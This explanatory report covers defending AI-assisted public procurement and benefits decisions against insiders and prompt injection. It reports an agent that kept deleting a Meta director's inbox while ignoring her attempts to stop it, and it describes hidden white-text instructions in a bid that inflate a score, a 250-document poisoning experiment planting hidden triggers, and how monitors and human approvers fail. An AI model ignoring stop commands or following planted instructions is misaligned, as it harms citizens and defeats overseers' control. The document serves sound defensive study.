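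The reviewer needs to understand procurement as well as software. An engineer may think a sentence about depots is harmless, but a procurement officer would notice that the published criteria never mention depots.

The editor should not be able to choose her reviewer. Suppose 5% of employees would go along with a corrupt change, independently of one another, and 19 colleagues are qualified to review it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. If the software assigns a reviewer at random, the chance that this person is willing is 5%. The software must also stop the editor from withdrawing and resubmitting the change until she gets the reviewer she wants.

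A second approver also makes bribery more expensive, though mainly when good records make detection likely. At a 2% chance of getting caught, Firm B would have to pay each person about €4,000, or €8,000 in total. At 30%, the total would be €120,000, more than the €100,000 profit it expects from the street-light contract. Each person Firm B approaches might also report the attempt. If 30% of employees would do so, the chance that nobody reports it falls from 70% with one employee to 49% with two.

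### Signed versions

Approving a text achieves little if an administrator can replace it afterwards. To prevent this, the software calculates a hash of everything that affects a decision, including the system prompt, the model's version number, the tool permissions and the policies. A hash is a short string that identifies the exact contents of a file. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash.

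The editor and the reviewer each sign the hash with a secret key stored on a personal device. Whenever the tender system starts, it recalculates the hash and checks both signatures. If an administrator has secretly added the depot sentence, the hashes don't match and the system doesn't run. The software thus enforces the rule that xAI's employee got around.

Someone still maintains the program that checks the signatures, so changes to that program need two people as well. The city also has to trust the supplier to some extent. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the city can record the version number it was promised but can't inspect the model itself. Rescoring the same set of past bids every night and comparing the scores would reveal a large change to the model, but probably not one that affects only a particular firm.

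In an emergency, there may be no time to find a second person, so one employee should be able to switch the system off or restore the last signed version, but not install new text. A coerced employee could still use these powers to disrupt a tender, but not to choose the winner.

### Logs the administrator cannot edit

An ordinary log is a file, and whoever administers the computer can usually edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

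hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If the administrator alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

An administrator who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate all the hashes. The software should therefore send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the city's audit office, every few minutes. The administrator can't change that copy, so a rewritten log will no longer match it. The outside body should also keep a full copy of the entries. With only the hashes, it could prove that someone changed the log but couldn't recover the original entries.

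The same method would help in cases like one in Nepal, where police allege that a group altered sealed bids after the deadline. If the portal had sent a hash of every bid to an outside body at the deadline, anyone could have shown later that a price had changed.

It would not have stopped the group from reading the bids. To prevent that, the portal can encrypt the bids and split the key between two offices, so that neither can open a bid alone. A support worker at Coinbase needs to read customer records all day, so splitting keys wouldn't work there. The practical remedy is to limit how many records each person can open and look for patterns across employees.

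### What collusion defeats

All these controls rely on people who don't act together. The table shows who would have to cooperate to get around each one.

| Control | What it stops one insider from doing | Who can defeat it together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Changing the prompt or a permission alone | The editor and the reviewer |
| Signed versions | Replacing the approved text | The two people who sign, or those who maintain the signature check |
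| Outside copy of the log | Erasing a change | The administrator and whoever keeps the copy |
| Separate auditor | Controlling the investigation | The agency's head and the auditor, or a superior of both |

If a corrupt editor and reviewer collude, they can approve the depot sentence, but they can't remove their signatures from a log that the audit office holds, so an investigator can find the change years later and see who approved it. Either of them may also confess before the other does, in return for a lighter punishment.

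The earlier figure of 5% assumed that employees are corrupt independently of one another. That is least realistic when the corruption starts at the top, because a director can hire loyal staff, move uncooperative reviewers to other jobs and press a subordinate to approve. Prosecutors in Albania accuse both the director of AKSHI and her deputy. In many agencies, the people in those two posts would be the obvious pair to approve an important change.

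That is the main argument for having separate organisations build the system, use it for procurement and audit it. AKSHI built and runs Diella, and it also buys technology for the state. If Diella came to evaluate AKSHI's tenders, AKSHI would be running the system that judged its own purchases. It would be safer for the procurement office to control the criteria and for an independent audit office to have its own copy of the logs, with neither able to dismiss the other's staff. The two offices would also need to answer to different superiors, which is difficult in a country where the prime minister is responsible for both the system and its builder.

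Auditors and investigators can be corrupt too. Prosecutors suspect a former head of Albania's forensic police of leaking secret documents to help Agasi while he was on the run, and a former head of the state intelligence service of giving Agasi information. These allegations are also unproven. Albeu's *Helped Ergys Agasi while he was on the run* reports that an appeals court upheld the former forensic chief's detention in November 2026.

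Even honest reviewers and auditors may not notice that someone rigged a tender before it reached the AI system. Suppose the official who writes the criteria takes a bribe from Firm B and puts the depot requirement in the published tender. The prompt then matches the criteria, both signatures are valid and the log is complete. Rival firms can still object that the requirement has nothing to do with maintaining street lights, unless someone has bribed or threatened them into silence.

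## Whether an official's approval stops an attack

No award in the tender office takes effect until an official signs it, so an honest and attentive official could stop a manipulated award even after every other safeguard has failed. But officials refuse only what looks wrong to them, and much of what this official sees comes from the system the attacker manipulated.

### What the official sees

In the street-light tender, the official gets a draft that awards the contract to Firm B by 83.4 points to 83, with a page of reasons. The official can recalculate the price points in a minute and ask the issuing body about a certificate, but checking B's 32 points for quality means reading both firms' maintenance plans, which could take an afternoon. If B hid an instruction in white text, its bid would look ordinary on the official's screen.

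Prompt injection can also deceive staff. A model that has followed B's hidden instruction writes the reasons for the score as well, and the official relies on them, so B deceives the official without making contact. The usual defences against phishing don't help, because the draft does come from the city's own system, and a call to the IT department would confirm that.

Refusing is also harder than signing. An official who signs can rely on the draft's reasons for naming B the winner. Refusing means giving new reasons, delaying the repairs and possibly facing a complaint from B.

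### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to check less for themselves. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as the tender official would by never opening B's bid. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the official would by reading a thin maintenance plan and still signing off on 32 points.

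Green's cases include London police officers who used a live facial recognition system and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. The tender office is exposed to this effect because a manipulated model supplies the explanation. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not remove the bias.

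Other experiments on public decisions have found less deference. In one, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a follow-up, participants tended to accept predictions of poor performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of the source. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who followed its recommendations when they matched the officers' professional judgement. Explanations made no difference to the officers' trust.

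These results suggest that officials can resist bad advice if they already have a view of the case. An official who has read only the model's summary has no such view. Even an official with a prior view offers little protection if that view favors the outcome the attacker wants. For example, if the official already thinks well of Firm B, an inflated score for B will look like confirmation.

Checking the output isn't always enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. In a tender, a generic check would be to confirm that the points add up, but they would add up in a manipulated award too. An official's assurance that the file was checked is therefore weak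 evidence that the check could have revealed an attack.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. At some point, 62% of users had also bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A tender official can't turn off the signature requirement, but signing files in batches has much the same effect.

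An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the two follows from the published counts:

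| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both the automated check and the testers' review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers rejected about 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, well below their overall rate, but six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

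Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An official who approves 200 files a day reaches the 50th within about two hours.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own software, so they need independent confirmation. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake had no consequences for them, and an official who signs a public contract has more reason to look closely. But anyone who read the dangerous command could see that it was dangerous, whereas two extra points for quality look normal. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

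### One hostile file in 5,000

Suppose an official in a benefits office approves 200 files a day, and one file in 5,000 is hostile. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the official has 2.4 minutes for each file. A hostile file arrives once every 25 working days on average.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

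Experts have the same difficulty in their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital's radiologists agreed to have test mammograms mixed into their normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers among the test cases. Six of them later reviewed the same test cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them.

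One in 5,000 (0.02%) is much rarer than 1%. The closest evidence comes from a phone game in which players looked for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At 27%, the benefits official would catch two or three of the 10 hostile files in a year. This is a rough guide, because reading a claim differs from searching a picture, and the players could at least see what they were looking for.

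Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer. That would support giving officials a short period to withdraw a signature. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the chance to correct an answer has not helped in more difficult searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. Making people wait before they answer has not solved the problem either, so a delay on the "approve" button probably wouldn't help an agency much.

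Experience may also teach officials not to be suspicious. When hostile files are this rare, most of an official's suspicions will be false alarms, as they are for an automatic detector. Each false alarm takes time and delays an honest person's claim, so it is reasonable for officials to become less suspicious, but this makes them more likely to approve a hostile file.

### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

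Many governments treat human approval as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that an official can override the machine, and some demand "meaningful" human oversight. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule with a token signature. The power to override is of limited use because people often override recommendations they should accept. American judges, for example, frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which has led to more detention. None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight.

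Green concludes that these rules fail to help and also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame from the agency's leaders and the supplier to the employee who signed. In the tender office, the city could say that a human made the award, and the official would have to answer for a quality score they had no time to check.

Green gives the example of Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the program's score. He points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany a sentence the judge would have reached without it. If the score is meant to improve sentences, it has to influence them, so its errors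 can affect them too.

He doesn't want agencies to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Green is concerned with errors and bias, but his argument is stronger when someone is attacking the system. Any official would notice some of an algorithm's ordinary errors, but an attacker can aim for one that officials are likely to miss. Some of the guidance he surveys also treats constant agreement with the algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. An official could satisfy that guidance by refusing 5% of files at random, which would stop one hostile file every two years in the benefits office.

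One reply is that human review works when it is selective and independent, and that most of the failures come from asking people to approve everything after they have seen the machine's answer. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a few important questions than at many small ones. This is weak evidence about attacks, though, since users may reject a plan because they would prefer another, and nobody tested whether they notice a manipulated one.

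The reply supports better forms of review, but it doesn't justify a rule that merely requires a signature. It is also compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency that claims its review is selective and independent can plant errors and measure how many its officials catch.

At an event in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026, a government technology news site). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let AI tools do the work and report back to staff, while restricting the tools' access rights and monitoring them continuously.

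Their positions may be closer than they sound, because a human can be in the loop without approving every step. Rojas is right about the workload, and the research on fatigue suggests that spending more staff time on routine approvals would add little security. But his approach relies on the agent's report back, which could be misleading if the agent has been manipulated. Monitoring helps only if the information comes from outside the agent. At the event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal similarly recommended placing security controls outside the model and giving employees a way to stop it.

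### Reading the source before the AI's view

The tender official could read the bids and enter a provisional score before the software shows the model's score. If the official gives B 26 points for quality and the model gives 32, the official has a reason to reread the bid. An official who sees the 32 first may just find reasons to justify it.

This design gives the official the independent view that seems to have helped the Dutch police officers, and hidden text can't influence a person who never sees it. It also takes a lot of time, because the official does most of the work that the model was supposed to save. A city could manage it for a tender with five bids, but the benefits official, with 2.4 minutes per file, could not. It would also fail if officials started entering a safe middle score without reading, so the software should record how their provisional scores vary.

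### Blind rescoring of a random sample

An agency with many files can have a second official score a random sample without seeing the model's score or reasons. Anthropic's automated check uses a similar principle. It receives the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. In tests, the check performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results.

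At 200 files a day, a 5% sample is 10 files, which take five hours to rescore at half an hour each. A single hostile file has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so this design does little against a bidder who attacks once. It works much better against repeated attacks. If a fraudster submits the same text with 1,000 claims, the sample will include about 50 of them.

Rescoring also has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary disagreement. If two honest scores for the same bid typically differ by four points, a two-point rise in one bid would be too small to detect. But if someone has altered the system prompt so that every bid from Firm B gains two points, rescoring 64 of B's bids would reveal it, because random differences shift the average of 64 by only about half a point. An ordinary program should draw the sample, since text in a file could influence a model's choice.

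### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener when they have found a fake. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tests also make people better at finding real targets. Participants searched for a letter T among L-like shapes. They found more of the rare real targets when the researchers added extra targets and pointed these out afterwards, without raising more false alarms.

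The improvement depended on how closely a target resembled the planted ones. In a second experiment, with the letters T and O as targets, the benefit for each letter grew with the number of times that letter was planted. An agency that plants only files containing strange commands may therefore train its officials to find only strange commands. It should also plant plausible summaries that leave out an important fact, and scores that the evidence doesn't support.

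Chen and Howe are less optimistic about planted cases. In two laboratory experiments modelled on breast screening, they compared planted cases with the Australian practice of having two people read every image, at the same workload. Planted cases were not convincingly better than double reading at helping people tell targets from other images. In the more realistic experiment, people given planted cases found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they had mainly become readier to say "yes". Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading, so it is not a certain remedy either.

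The number of planted cases matters too. Planting two a day would bring the share of hostile-looking files in the benefits office to about 1%, and at that rate Wolfe's participants still missed 30% of targets. Reaching 10% would take about 22 a day. Chen and Howe raised the share of targets from 4% to 44%, an increase no office could copy.

Two planted files a day would still be useful for measurement. Over a year, 500 of them would be enough to estimate an official's detection rate to within about four percentage points. The 10 real attacks provide very little information, especially because nobody knows about the ones that succeeded. The agency could then distinguish an official who agrees with the model because it is right from one who has stopped reading. The software must prevent a planted file from taking legal effect, even if the official approves it.

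### Approval only for consequential steps

An agency can also ask for approval less often. If the benefits official reviewed 10 files a day instead of 200, the time for each could rise from 2.4 minutes to 48, which is enough to read the documents before the summary.

Fewer requests alone won't make people vigilant. Even early in their sessions, the Claude Code testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands. The benefit depends on how the official uses the extra time and which 10 files the agency chooses. If it chose them at random, 95% of hostile files would go through without review. It should instead choose files by what an attacker could gain from them, such as those involving large payments, changes to bank details or tenders decided by a few points. An ordinary program should apply these rules, because hostile text in a file could lead a model to classify that file as routine.

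Attackers can adapt to such rules. If every payment above €10,000 needs approval, a fraudster will claim €9,900, perhaps several times under different names. The program can add up payments to the same bank account, and the agency can include some of the smaller claims in its random sample, so that a human may still read the file of someone who stays below the limit.

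## Which powers to delegate, and how to recover from a compromise

Each defence in the tender office, including the official's signature, stops some attacks and misses others. The city therefore has to decide which tasks to give the AI system, and what to do after discovering that someone has manipulated one of them.

### The cautious position

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that dropping a repetitive task of little value may be safer than giving it to an agent.

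David C of the UK's NCSC instead sets the limit at tasks where the risk remaining after all defences would be intolerable. He fears a repeat of SQL injection. Websites came to depend on databases before most developers had dealt with the weakness, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice rules out most uses of official authority. A decision that binds someone is rarely low-risk for that person, and a tender file is sensitive while the bids are sealed.

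### The case for going further

Many governments are going further anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation. McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that the UAE, whose Abu Dhabi programme is among the most ambitious, has created TAMM Global to license its AI government platform to other states.

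The main attraction of delegating powers to an AI system is better service. In a speech reported in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, asked whether an agency's chatbot is there to answer questions about refunds or to get valid refunds processed. Processing the refund helps the taxpayer far more, but it requires access that the Five Eyes agencies would withhold.

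Supporters also expect better standards to reduce the danger. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood make this case in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs President Trump's AI agenda. They accept that attackers can hijack agents and that agencies have legitimate reasons to hesitate. They propose security standards for developers, clear guidance on deployment and research funding so that agencies can adopt agents sooner. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) also expects real value from agents but warns that their capabilities are developing faster than the rules needed to keep them safe.

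Supporters can also point to corruption in the process that AI would replace. People allegedly rigged tenders in Nepal and Albania without having to fool an AI system.

The cautious side assumes that nobody can yet measure the remaining risk well enough to accept it where a single successful attack would do serious harm. Governments that are expanding their use of these systems assume that several layers of control can reduce it below the risk in the process they are replacing. Neither side has good figures, because nobody has measured how often attacks on official decisions succeed.

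Two arrangements with the same average number of false approvals can differ in how large their worst losses are. Suppose one corrupt official in a benefits office sells 50 false approvals a year. The office replaces its officials with a model, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a text that gets 5,000 false claims through before anyone notices. Both arrangements average 50 false approvals a year. But at €3,000 per claim, the official costs the office €150,000 every year, while the model costs nothing in most years and €15 million in a bad one. The model has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

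A city with a very corrupt tender office might still reasonably accept the trade if it can limit the damage from a bad year and recover from it.

### A test for one power at a time

"Should the city use AI in procurement?" is too broad a question to answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For official decisions, a city could ask four questions about each power:

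- Who can write text that the system reads?
- How large is the possible harm, and can the city reverse it?
- How soon would someone notice?
- Can the affected person appeal?

For powers that involve money, the answers about harm and timing give a rough limit on the loss:

Worst-case loss = r × t × (1 − b)

The most the city can lose is r × t × (1 − b), where r is the most the system can pay out per day, t is the number of days before someone notices, and b is the share of the money that the city can get back. If an agent can release €20,000 a day, the city checks its accounts every 30 days and it recovers 20%, it can lose €480,000. With a limit of €5,000, a daily check and the same recovery rate, it can lose €4,000, although the model is just as easy to fool.

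Good monitoring reduces t further. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack by trying it on the live system, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. Watching for failed calls helps less against a bidder who has rehearsed on a similar model.

| | Answering questions | Scoring bids | Releasing payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the system | Anyone who uses the chatbot | Every bidder | Suppliers, and anyone who tampers with an invoice |
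| Harm | A firm acts on a false answer | The wrong firm wins, which is cheap to correct before signature and expensive afterwards | Money goes to a stranger and may be gone within a day |
| When someone notices | Often the same day, by checking the published tender | Possibly never | Perhaps a month later, when the real supplier asks for its money |
| Appeal | The firm can ask an official | Losing bidders can object, but may never see the hidden text | The city is the victim and has to pursue the recipient |

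The city can delegate **answering questions** if the chatbot reads only published documents and can't open bids. A user who types a hostile command then mostly spoils their own answer. An insider could still edit the system prompt so that the chatbot gives rival firms the wrong deadline. The software should therefore take deadlines directly from the tender register, and the city should treat the published notice as authoritative.

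**Scoring bids** does badly on the test, mainly because a manipulated score looks like an honest one. Appeals also protect less than they seem to, because a losing firm needs some reason to suspect the winner's score before it will appeal. The city could let the model extract facts, point out missing documents and give a second opinion after an official has entered a provisional score. It should not let the model's judgement decide a close tender.

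**Releasing payments** is easier to secure than scoring, even though it looks like the most dangerous of the three, because the city has independent sources for nearly everything it needs to check. An ordinary program can compare the invoice with the contract and the record of completed work, then pay only the account in the supplier register. The model can read the invoice and prepare the payment without any power to release it. Changing a supplier's account should require a call-back and a delay, because a criminal who can't redirect the payment will try to change the register.

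The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving AI systems little autonomy at first, increasing it in stages, and keeping a way to reduce it after failures. In the tender office, each increase should depend on whether the whole process catches planted attacks.

### Recovering from a compromise

Suppose an official in a benefits office finds a hidden command in a claim that the AI system approved three months ago. The claimant may have been the only one to use it, or hundreds of others may have sent the same text.

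The office first has to stop the agent. An ordinary program should cut the agent's access to payments and records, because a manipulated agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Crovitz and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and ignored her attempts to stop it. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. The office also has to hold any payments the agent has already queued.

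Stopping everything could do more harm than the attack, because some people depend on those payments. A long shutdown would also help an attacker who wants to discredit the state. Officials could instead keep paying existing claimants at last month's rate while they handle new claims by hand. This needs preparation, since an office that has moved its experienced caseworkers elsewhere can't bring them back quickly.

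Next, the office preserves the evidence: the original claims, the tool results, the logs, and the exact versions of the model, system prompt and permissions. Staff should not delete or "clean" the hostile file. The supplier may replace the model at any time, so the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available.

Advice differs on whether to contain a compromise or preserve evidence first. IBTimes UK's *What To Do After a Cyberattack* puts containment first, while NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists evidence collection just before shutdown. Cutting the agent's access but leaving the computer on largely avoids the conflict, because it prevents the agent from doing more damage and preserves its working memory.

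The office can then look for other affected decisions. If someone changed the system prompt, every decision made under the altered prompt is suspect. If the attack came in a document, the office searches other files for similar text and looks for cases in which the agent reused notes or letters from an infected case. A search for the exact words will miss rewritten versions, so the office can also rerun the stored claims on a clean copy of the system, with the suspicious text removed, and see which results change.

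Recovery also requires estimating how many manipulated claims the search missed. Suppose the system decided 4,000 claims in the relevant period and the search finds 60 with hidden text. Officials closely examine a random 300 of the remaining 3,940 and find no manipulation. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the remainder, or roughly 39 claims, could still be affected. Whether that justifies checking every file depends on how much each claim is worth.

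Officials should redo the suspect decisions themselves, working from the original documents without seeing the first result, because the same model may make the same mistake if it reads the same file again. Reviewing all 4,000 claims at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, or five weeks for ten full-time officials. They should start with people whom the system may have wrongly refused, since those people may have no other income.

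An office may have to report a compromise before it has made the new decisions. IBTimes UK notes that under British data protection rules, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. It may need to tell other authorities too, if they relied on a false entry. A letter to a claimant should explain how to get help and should not treat them as a suspect just because their file fell in the affected period.

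Before restarting the system, the office has to close the route the attacker used. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to check that the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Senior leaders should then accept the remaining risk before the agents resume work. The system can restart with fewer powers than before.

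Restoring an old system prompt won't help if someone has poisoned the model itself. Crovitz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such triggers are hard to find and remove, so an office with good reason to suspect one should switch to a different model.

### The legal status of manipulated decisions

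A manipulated decision usually stays in force until someone sets it aside. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an administrative act is void only in narrow cases, mainly when it has a defect that is both particularly serious and obvious. A score that hidden text has raised slightly is unlikely to be such a defect.

Section 48 of the Act lets the authority withdraw an unlawful decision even after the time for appeals has passed, and the withdrawal can take effect from the day the authority issued the decision. Someone who received money can usually keep it if they relied on the decision and their reliance deserves protection, for example because they have spent the money. They can't claim this protection if they obtained the decision by fraud, threats or bribery, gave substantially false or incomplete information, or knew that the decision was unlawful. The authority has one year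 to act after learning the relevant facts, except in cases of fraud, threats or bribery, which have no such limit.

A claimant who hid a command in a claim would therefore lose the money. But if an insider altered the system prompt and the system then overpaid thousands of people who knew nothing about it, many of them could keep what they had spent, and the state would bear the loss.

It is less clear whether hidden text amounts to fraud when no official reads the file, since the text has deceived only a machine. The authority could still withdraw the decision because the claimant would have known it was unlawful, but the one-year limit would then apply, which gives the authority another reason to investigate quickly. It must also show that the decision was unlawful, which a hidden command doesn't prove by itself, because the claimant may have been entitled to the benefit anyway.

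Section 48 would not cover the street-light contract, because German public contracts fall under private law. Under private law, the city could contest the contract for fraudulent deception within a year of discovering it, but Firm B may have replaced half the lamps by then.

### Robodebt

Australia had to correct automated decisions on a very large scale, although nobody had attacked the system. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year.

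Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over 26 fortnights made it look as if they had earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had correctly reported no income for that period. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. In May 2020 it announced it would refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

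The people affected by Robodebt were comparatively easy to find because their debts were calculated by the same known method. Decisions made by a manipulated language model share no such feature, so without stored inputs and prompt versions an agency might have to reopen every case. The people harmed by Robodebt also had to prove the error themselves, and the scheme ran for years despite many complaints and appeals. A right of appeal should therefore count for little in the delegation test if few people can use it or if the agency doesn't learn from the results.

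### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets the most specific European duty, but it is not yet in force for government systems of this kind. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Its wording also seems broad enough to include prompt injection, though it doesn't mention it.

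The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The list includes decisions on public benefits and asylum claims, but not public procurement. The tender office's scoring system could therefore fall outside Article 15 even after 2027, in which case the city would have to write similar requirements into its supplier contract.

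The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires public bodies to secure personal data, and it sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches as UK law. The rule covers unauthorised changes as well as leaks, so a manipulated agent that changes a claimant's record can trigger the duty to report. However, many bids contain little personal data, and raising a company's quality score would probably not count as a personal data breach.

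In the United States, much of the current work on agents is voluntary guidance from the standards institute NIST. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published incident practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit those that deploy them. The agencies define a control incident as significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. An agent that follows a prompt injection has received an instruction, so the agencies don't treat the injection as the main cause of a control incident. A public body could still use the same recovery steps after such an attack, which may count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

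NIST's work on identity is closer to what a tender office needs. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it with ten principles in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and can be revoked by the organisation. A separate mechanism should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

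NIST plans to test these principles with commercial products and publish a practice guide with working examples. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to single agents and groups of agents. In November it released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. A city buying an agent now therefore can't rely on a supplier's promise to comply with them and should ask which ones the product meets.
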